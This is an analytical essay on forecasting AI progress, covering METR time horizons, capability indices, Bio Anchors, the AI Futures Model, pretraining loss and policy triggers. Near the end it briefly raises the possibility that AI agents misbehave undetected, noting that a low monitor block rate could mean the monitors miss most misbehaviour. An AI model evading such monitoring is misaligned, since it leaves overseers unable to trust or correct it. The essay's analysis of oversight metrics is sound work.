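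Human help makes company milestones hard to interpret. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both can be true, because OpenAI's definition allows the intern to work under human direction.

Naam has therefore found a real gap, though the ratios of 33 and 41 probably overstate how much worse AI is at real work than at benchmarks. His estimates, which are in minutes, are still more useful than METR's, which are in hours, to a manager deciding how large a job to give AI unsupervised. A fair comparison would time people who know a project on a random sample of its actual tasks and have AI attempt the same sample. AI companies could do this, although it would take a lot of their researchers' time.

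### Right once and right every time

A model can have a high average score and still be unreliable. A score from a single try at each question doesn't show whether the model would get the same question right again.

Two models with the same average score can fail in very different ways. Suppose both get 90% on a single try, and each question is then asked ten times. The first model always fails the same tenth of the questions and always gets the rest right, so it answers 90% of them correctly all ten times. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing any question on each try, so it answers only 35% of them correctly all ten times. People can learn what the first model is bad at and avoid those questions, but they have to check every answer from the second.

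One answer is to measure and publish a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses instead of summarising it with a single score. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). They call models "jagged" because the models perform like experts on some hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is a step in this direction and is more informative than its overall success rates.

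Marcus wants time horizons at 95% or 99% success, since he thinks unreliability is the main problem with this kind of AI. These would be very useful, but METR can't easily produce them. Across 228 tasks, an AI that succeeds 99% of the time will fail about two and one that succeeds 97% of the time will fail about seven, so luck can easily hide the difference. The tasks would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of them are impossible because of a fault, even a flawless AI scores 98%. METR's January revision changed 53 tasks and removed 15, which suggests that faults of some kind were fairly common.

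Also, some uses of AI may not need such high reliability. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it is almost never wrong, with an AI scientist, which can be wrong nine times out of ten and still change the world if someone can tell which discovery is the good one. In mathematics, a computer can often check the proof, which may partly explain why AI has solved so many open problems while it is still unreliable at ordinary jobs.

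### The missing unit

Unlike the objections so far, Lewis's main argument would apply even to a test that measured the right ability. He thinks AI capability has no natural unit, so scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much.

Temperature has a unit, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. Scientists call a scale with this property an interval scale. Exam marks lack this property. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the marks don't show that she is 50% better. For the same reason, a rise of ten points on a benchmark might be a huge advance or a trivial one.

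People who want to know whether AI progress is speeding up need equal units. Lewis found that on METR's tasks each extra 6% of the total score corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. Five imaginary models, released six months apart, could then have these results:

| Model | Tasks completed | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | | 1 hour | |
| B | 46% | 6 points | 2 hours | 1 hour |
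| C | 52% | 6 points | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| D | 58% | 6 points | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| E | 64% | 6 points | 16 hours | 8 hours |

For the same models doing the same tasks, a chart of the tasks completed is a straight line, while a chart of the time horizons curves steeply upwards. Both charts can be arithmetically correct, so someone could argue either that AI progress is steady or that it is exploding by choosing which one to publish.

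A model's time horizon probably doesn't rise in proportion to its capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, at 719. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, the step between these two versions would be bigger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Lewis suggests that the time horizon overstates the step because human working time grows exponentially as tasks get harder. A mathematics student might need weeks for a problem that a specialist solves in an afternoon, but that doesn't make the specialist dozens of times better at mathematics.

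Lewis thinks capability indices have the same problem, even though they look more scientific. The size of the gap between two models depends on the S-shaped curve that the index uses to turn benchmark scores into capability. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a cut-off at each end fitted the data just as well. Their index also put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier one. They suggested that people had got used to the models released in between, or that there was too little data on older models. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation because the index never measured impressiveness.

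He also questions the 2024 acceleration that appears in both Epoch's index and METR's horizons. Companies released the first reasoning models then, but new benchmarks on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. These benchmarks separate models more sharply, by a factor of about one and a half on average, so the same improvement produces a bigger rise in the score. METR's results could be distorted in a similar way, because its collection combines very short tasks with longer ones that also separate models more sharply. If both measures share this distortion, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

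One odd result supports his view of METR's task collection. Opus 4.6 failed a few of the short tasks, and changing those failures to passes shortens its time horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls his explanation of the 2024 acceleration far from conclusive. The data would look the same if AI progress had really sped up and the index had correctly adjusted for the sharper tests. His argument that "twice the time horizon" doesn't mean "twice as capable" is stronger. METR can reply that it never claimed the two were equivalent, and that hours are still a meaningful unit because employers pay for them. A model that can do four-hour jobs may well be worth more than one that can do two-hour jobs, but it won't necessarily be worth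 twice as much, since some developers worked more slowly with AI in 2025.

Many uses of indicators remain valid despite this argument. A forecaster can predict next year's longest time horizon without believing that hours measure intelligence, and a government can decide to act when models reach a certain score, since it only needs to know whether they have reached it. But it is a mistake to treat the steepness of a chart as the speed of AI progress in general.

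Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad substitute, because a doubling of unemployment would obviously matter. But they can be slow to show anything. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to see. For narrower questions, he recommends more specific measures. Someone worried about AI and cyberattacks could track the number of incidents, the price of insurance and the number of newly reported software flaws, all in units people already understand.

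## Whether a measured trend can be turned into a date

A forecaster can calculate a date for AGI from measurements by assuming what AGI requires and how progress will continue. If the forecaster states these assumptions, anyone who disagrees with one can change it and see how much the date moves.

### Biological Anchors

In her 2020 Biological Anchors model, Ajeya Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train an AGI and how long developers would need to get that much. She measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs. Nobody knew how many an AGI would take, so Cotra made five guesses, including one based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average of them.

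Developers also find better algorithms. If a new algorithm can train an equally good model with half the computing, each chip is worth two under the old one. Multiplying physical computing by this gain in efficiency gives "effective compute", and the wait for AGI is then:

years = log(effective compute needed ÷ effective compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of the largest training run so far. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, reaching that level would take 12 years.

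Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed her model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten and concluded that most of its premises had held up but its date no longer looked plausible. Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when the gain was about 200%, or a threefold improvement, according to later data.

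Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 a program could match AlexNet, a system from 2012, with 44 times less computing. That is a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for AGI because researchers can work directly on improving results on a narrow test but can't do that for a machine nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. She had therefore based her estimate on the wrong task and adjusted it in the wrong direction. She had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

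The projected date depends heavily on the assumed yearly gain in efficiency. In Epoch AI's data, which Alexander uses, physical compute for training grows by a factor of 3.6 each year. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.7 each year, and the hypothetical trillionfold gap takes 18 years to close. If efficiency triples each year, the gap takes less than 12 years to close.

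Alexander also thinks Cotra's guesses about the brain have held up, since they fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go. This is much harder to check than a growth rate, which five years of data can show to be wrong. Nobody can measure how much computing an AGI needs until somebody builds one.

### From 27 hours to a year of work

A forecast from time horizons needs less theory. If the longest horizon today is H, the horizon that would count as the milestone is T, and horizons double every d months, then:

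months to wait = d × log₂(T ÷ H)

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest 50% horizon of any public model at 27 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away, and a year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings away. The date horizons reach either length depends on whether they keep doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, or return to the older rate of every 7 months.

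Forecasters may also want to allow for AI performing worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI were 33 times shorter than benchmarks implied. Closing that gap would take five more doublings, which adds 18 months at the fast rate or 35 at the slow one.

| Milestone | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
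|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work, on METR's tests | 2.6 | 9 months (August 2027) | 18 months (May 2028) |
| A year of work, on METR's tests | 6.2 | 22 months (September 2028) | 43 months (June 2030) |
| A month of work, 33-fold discount | 7.7 | 28 months (March 2029) | 54 months (May 2031) |
| A year of work, 33-fold discount | 11.3 | 41 months (April 2030) | 79 months (June 2033) |

This discount is only illustrative, because Naam estimated the gap at 80% success, while METR's 27-hour figure is for 50%. At 50%, the gap looks closer to twelvefold, which would add 13 or 25 months instead.

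All eight dates come from one measurement, yet they span nearly six years. Most of that spread comes from the forecaster's choices of threshold, rate and discount. METR's work fixes the starting point fairly well, and an error in it would matter less. If the true horizon were half of what METR reports, each date would be delayed by one doubling time.

The threshold is the hardest to defend. An AI that can do a year-long programming project might still be unable to run a hospital ward, so 2,000 hours may be too low a bar for AGI. It may also be too high, since few office workers ever spend a year on one task without help or feedback. The date also depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The gap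 is 3.4 doublings, or about a year at the fast rate.

The choice of rate mattered just as much in early 2025. METR's first report mentioned that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this rested on only six models. Starting from a one-hour horizon in March 2025, a cautious reader using a seven-month doubling time would have expected month-long tasks in mid-2029, while someone who trusted the six models could have expected them in 2027.

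A forecast can also avoid the discount by starting from workplace data. OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, doubling roughly every five months. If that continued, its agents would reach a month of work around mid-2029 and a year around the end of 2030. This calculation is rough and uses only seven months of data from one company, but it concerns tasks that people actually wanted done.

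### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a more elaborate calculation in December 2025. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The original model worked in four steps:

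1. Estimate how fast effective compute is growing, and how time horizons rise with it.
2. Choose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need.
3. Find the effective compute that corresponds to that horizon.
4. Project effective compute forward, with AI doing more and more of the research, until it reaches that level.

Each forecaster enters a range of values for every assumption. A computer runs the model many times with different values from those ranges, and the results form a probability distribution over dates.

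By August 2026 the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons as the anchor. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They added two anchors, AI company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers).

The simple version of the uplift method works much like the calculation from time horizons. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated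 Coder in May 2028.

The threshold is clearer here than with time horizons, but the starting point is much less certain. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from METR's work with developers, as roughly a lower bound. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4. With his other assumptions unchanged, the wait is 44 months if the starting uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

OpenAI has since collected a different kind of estimate by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer to one version of the question was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, a team of 60 with agents would do as much as a team of 100 without them, which implies an uplift of about 1.7. This is still an opinion, but people may think harder about what they would give up than about how productive they feel.

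Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, since he had chosen the inputs without first working out what dates they would give. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Kokotajlo chose all the inputs himself, and the forecasters say they may have been subconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views. Eli Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he settled his inputs for uplift.

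### How the dates moved

The *AI 2027* scenario describes AI automating coding and then rapidly improving itself during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves expected this to happen later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. These are their median dates since then:

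| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (similar to an Automated Coder, but somewhat stronger) | After 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the dates moved later, along with the switch to the new model, and Kokotajlo explained that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. In April 2026 the dates moved about a year and a half earlier, mostly because of new time horizons from METR. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

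The longest 80% horizon in April was about 1.5 hours. A plain extrapolation puts three years of work, or 6,000 hours, 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year of work reduces the wait to 42 months at the new rate. The faster rate, which came from measurements, shortens the wait by about 18 months, and the new threshold, which came from Kokotajlo's impression of one model, shortens it by about 6 more.

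Even 42 months gives a date in late 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model's assumption that progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

The August update hardly changed the dates. In November the dates moved sharply earlier, even though the forecasters had switched to a more demanding milestone. A calculation ought to change when its inputs do, and outsiders can see which input changed, although some people have mocked how often the dates move.

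### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions, so its writers could compare them with events and use the result as another forecasting method. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July and put it at 70% to 90% in August.

The individual results varied a lot. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Its forecast for the leading company's value was $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

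How accurate the scenario's time-horizon prediction was depends on which version one uses. Real horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the chart published with the scenario, but that chart contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model that the chart was supposed to represent.

The date implied by a measured pace depends on how the pace is averaged. The scenario ends in superintelligence at the close of 2027, 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 33 months become 51, and superintelligence would arrive in the middle of 2029. The February grade of 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Across the whole range of averages considered, from 58% to 84%, superintelligence would arrive between July 2028 and January 2030.

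The method also assumes that the scenario is right about everything except speed. Coding scores and revenue in 2025 can't show whether the scenario's later steps, in which AI researchers build better AI researchers within months, would happen. Besides rescaling the timeline, Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted for the slower growth they expected in computing and staff, and put the period from automated coding to superintelligence at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

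### The November surprise

Most of the November change came from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

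All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

To get one of these dates, they kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. Filtering runs this way is sensible if the evidence is solid, but METR's range for the total speed-up went as low as 1.3. If that lower figure is right, the filter removed the most realistic runs and kept the most extreme ones. When a model gives an event a 4% chance and an uncertain estimate suggests that it happened, the low probability is some reason to doubt the estimate.

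When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They got late 2027 by extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, and mid-2028 by extrapolating what employees reported about their own productivity. All these methods give roughly the same period, but they depend heavily on data from one company.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blog thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up may therefore be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later. If so, AI agents need not have caused the speed-up, and we shouldn't expect it to keep growing as agents improve.

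Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's view that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. This is a weak reply to nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's faster rate also lasted, when agents weren't good enough to have caused it. METR may have a better reply in the evidence Anthropic removed from the public report. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano could explain much of the acceleration by faster growth in spending and other inputs, though their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed.

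In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already been describing the same acceleration.

### If the doubling time changes

All the simple extrapolations assume a constant rate. Suppose instead that the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time, or 10% more, than the one before. The waiting times from November 2026 are then:

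| Each doubling | A month of work | A year of work | A year, 33-fold discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 10% less time | 9 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| Takes the same time | 9 months | 22 months | 41 months |
| Takes 10% more time | 10 months | 29 months | 69 months |

A change in the rate hardly affects the nearest milestone, but it moves the most distant one by years. If doublings keep getting 10% shorter, infinitely many of them fit into 36 months, so AI would pass every threshold within three years. That can't literally happen, but it shows why people who expect a speed-up care less about the choice of threshold.

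There are two main reasons to expect doublings to get shorter. One is that AI does more of the research that produces better AI. The other is that as tasks get longer, they may not keep requiring new skills. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an AI which can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months too.

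The usual reason to expect a slowdown is that growth in computing power will slow. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when GPT-5 was new, suggested that horizons were growing quickly because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. That boost would end once reinforcement learning used as much computing power as the first stage of training, and it would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Training runs as a whole could keep growing at the recent rate only until 2026, when companies would finish their first gigawatt data centres.

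The first part of this argument hasn't come true so far, since METR still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. Progress also seems to depend less on larger training runs than the argument assumes. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year before, though they were very unsure. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. But human and AI researchers also need chips for experiments, so a shortage could still slow them down.

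Progress may not have sped up for every kind of ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. A straight line best fitted the fourth, which comes from a coding test called WeirdML V2. Models get five attempts and no outside tools on that test, and companies haven't focused their recent training on that sort of task.

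People might also slow AI down on purpose. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so predicting when AGI will arrive also requires a political forecast, and there is no trend line to base one on.

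### What pretraining loss adds

In November 2026 OpenAI released a new kind of evidence about the rate of progress. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.80 means about 45%.

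*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain's 2026 analysis for METR, compares the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

This could be a sign that AI has started to speed up its own development, but the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and automation only in part. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that most of the sudden fall might be delayed progress. The evidence is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that Greg Brockman described its model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

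The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. OpenAI's models began producing important mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76. A further drop to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. If gw is right, averaging the rate over the two slow years and the nine fast months is more sensible. That gives about 0.06 a year, so the same drop would take about 14 months.

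The measurement itself may also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. The figures also may not allow for a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

A more basic limitation of loss as a guide to AGI is that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Someone who had extrapolated loss in 2023 would have missed most of the progress over those years.

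Nobody knows what loss an AGI would have. OpenAI says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. It expects new abilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but it doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

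## Whether a date or an indicator serves decisions better

Some decisions have to rest on a date because they can't be made in stages. A council that builds a school in 2027 expects to use it into the 2080s, and a student choosing between medicine and law can't delay the choice until 2033 to see what AI can do by then. Both have to guess what the world will be like over the years the school or career will last, and today's test scores help only if someone turns them into a forecast.

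For other decisions, a planner can choose a trigger, an indicator level at which to act, and put off the expensive steps until AI reaches it. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £10 million to design and £200 million to run, and there is a 30% chance that workers will need it by 2035. A ministry that relies on a date has to decide now whether to spend the full £210 million. A ministry with a trigger can pay for the design now and run the scheme only if AI reaches the trigger, so its expected cost is £70 million. Waiting saves money only if AI reaches the trigger early enough for the ministry to start the scheme in time.

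### How early a trigger has to be

If a safeguard takes L months to build and the indicator doubles every d months, the indicator will double L/d times during the building work. The right level for the trigger is therefore:

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(L/d)

Take a safeguard that needs 24 months, such as a new inspection agency. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found recently, they will double 6.7 times before the agency opens, so the trigger has to be about one hundredth of the dangerous level. At the older rate of seven months, they will double 3.4 times, and the trigger can be about one eleventh. If the danger begins when AI can do a month of work (167 hours) half the time, the triggers are:

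| Time to build the safeguard | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53 hours | 92 hours |
| 12 months | 17 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 15.5 hours |

So a planner with a trigger still needs to forecast the rate, but only for the next two years, and mistakes in the forecast will show up fairly soon.

Public models have already reached tasks of 27 hours. Anyone who needs 24 months to prepare for month-long tasks is late at either rate of progress, but a six-month preparation can still wait a few months.

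A planner who expects the old rate and sets the trigger at 15.5 hours will get only 12 months' warning at the new rate, so the danger will arrive a year before the safeguard. A trigger of 1.6 hours, chosen for the new rate, will make the safeguard ready almost two years early if the old rate returns. If both rates are equally likely, the lower trigger is better whenever a month without protection is more than about twice as bad as a month with an idle safeguard.

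People disagree about how much harm acting too early or too late would do. Sarma and colleagues give the case for acting early: dangerous abilities without safeguards could do severe harm, while a team that can evaluate AI is useful even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050. They also give the case against: premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, nobody can count the inventions that never happened, and people can cite a possible catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution.

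Rates of progress also change after people have set their triggers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's capability index from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons from October 2024. A trigger meant to give 24 months' warning would give about 17 months after a 40% acceleration and less than 13 after a 90% one. It can take a long time to be confident that a rate has changed. Epoch AI published its comparison of four measures in April 2026, two years after its index sped up.

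Building safeguards faster reduces the need to forecast. If a safeguard takes six months to build, the two rates give triggers of 53 and 92 hours, so choosing the wrong rate does much less damage than if it takes 24 months. Governments can do some of the slow work in advance. Sarma and colleagues mention unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, all of which take years of legislation and administration.

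The time between checks also adds to the delay. If a ministry checks once a year, AI may pass the trigger the day after a check, and a safeguard that takes six months to put in place could then arrive 18 months later. At the fast rate, the ministry would have to lower its trigger from 53 hours to about 5. If it checked every three months, it would only have to lower the trigger to about 30 hours.

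Measurement error can make it unclear whether AI has reached a trigger. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, which includes the 15.5-hour trigger. METR's David Rein warned readers that the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to Lee. A cautious planner could act as soon as the top of the range passes the trigger, but would get more false alarms.

### What RAND recommends

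Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND study, recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for one date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the study proposes preparing for early AGI the same way. It also recommends that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how much a certain policy would delay or speed up AI. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can infer very little about whether a policy would change that chance.

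The study advises governments to decide in advance which developments should lead them to reassess their plans, such as AI completing multiweek software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. It recommends tracking several indicators in real time, because yearly assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrived in the late 2020s.

The right signal depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on pre-release tests of what AI can do, and labour policy mostly on changes in jobs and wages. They would fund research and training continuously, since stopping and restarting with every new forecast wastes money.

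The software trigger may come too late for policies that take a long time to put in place. If "multiweek" means 80 hours, AI would be able to do month-long tasks about four months after the trigger at the fast rate and seven months after it at the slow one, which is enough time to revise a plan but not to set up an agency.

Sarma and colleagues warn against trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. People disagree about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully predict. These are good reasons for flexibility, but the same history suggests that a trigger which leads only to a discussion may not change policy. A government could make a cheap first step automatic, such as paying for an outside evaluation,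 and leave the expensive steps to judgement.

Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the study's text. The human researchers set the direction, revised the drafts and checked every reference, after finding some that were wrong or didn't exist. The study mainly brings together existing work, so readers can check much of it against the original sources.

### A trigger that may already have gone off

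Some AI companies have adopted their own triggers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, explains that these companies name in advance the dangerous capabilities that would affect whether they develop or release a model.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets it when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. In a document for investors, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that report.

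The measurements can't settle whether AI has met Anthropic's rule. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as in an earlier period, with a range that included 2, but the result depends on which earlier period is used. If the fastest sustained earlier rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the estimate falls to about 1.6. Anthropic also decides whether AI has met the rule it wrote, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It could reduce this problem by naming the data and comparison period in advance and letting someone else do the calculation.

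Companies also need evidence that a model is still below a trigger. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that they justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some level. They can show this easily when a model fails a test that any dangerous model would pass. Once the model passes every available test, the company can't tell whether it is slightly above the level or far above it. Under a sensible rule, the company would then treat the model as having reached the trigger until somebody writes a harder test.

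### Progress that outsiders can't see

A trigger based on public models may go off late, because companies have stronger models that they haven't released. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches article critical of Anthropic, the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would more than double during that four-month delay. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone were consistent with Mythos being a single jump, and that only the internal models ruled this out.

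The obvious reply is that companies should share their internal measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three, covering how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the first results:

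- Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August, and had taken part in more than 90%.
- Monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents.
- Safety work received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development in one week of July.

The 26% is about half of RAND's trigger for automated research, if "led" and "substantially automated" mean roughly the same thing. The monitoring result is harder to use because a low rate of blocked decisions could mean either that the agents seldom misbehave or that the monitors miss most of their misbehavior. A planner would also need to know how often the monitors catch deliberate test cases.

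Sarma and colleagues think companies are best placed to track how much AI speeds up their research. But they see a collective action problem, because a company that publishes alone may help its competitors or attract regulators. They suggest that companies agree on standard formats now, so they could later share results securely with governments. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic used a similar argument to defend the redactions in METR's report. But a trigger needs only the rate, which a company can publish without explaining how it achieved it.

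Published numbers still need checking. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from that month to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could confirm such dates, but the public would have to trust them.

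### Stopping until the safeguard is ready

An agreed limit on development would solve the problem of lead time. Developers would stop at a certain level of capability until the safeguard existed, so nobody would have to forecast how fast AI will improve. With an ordinary trigger, AI keeps improving while people hurry to finish the safeguard.

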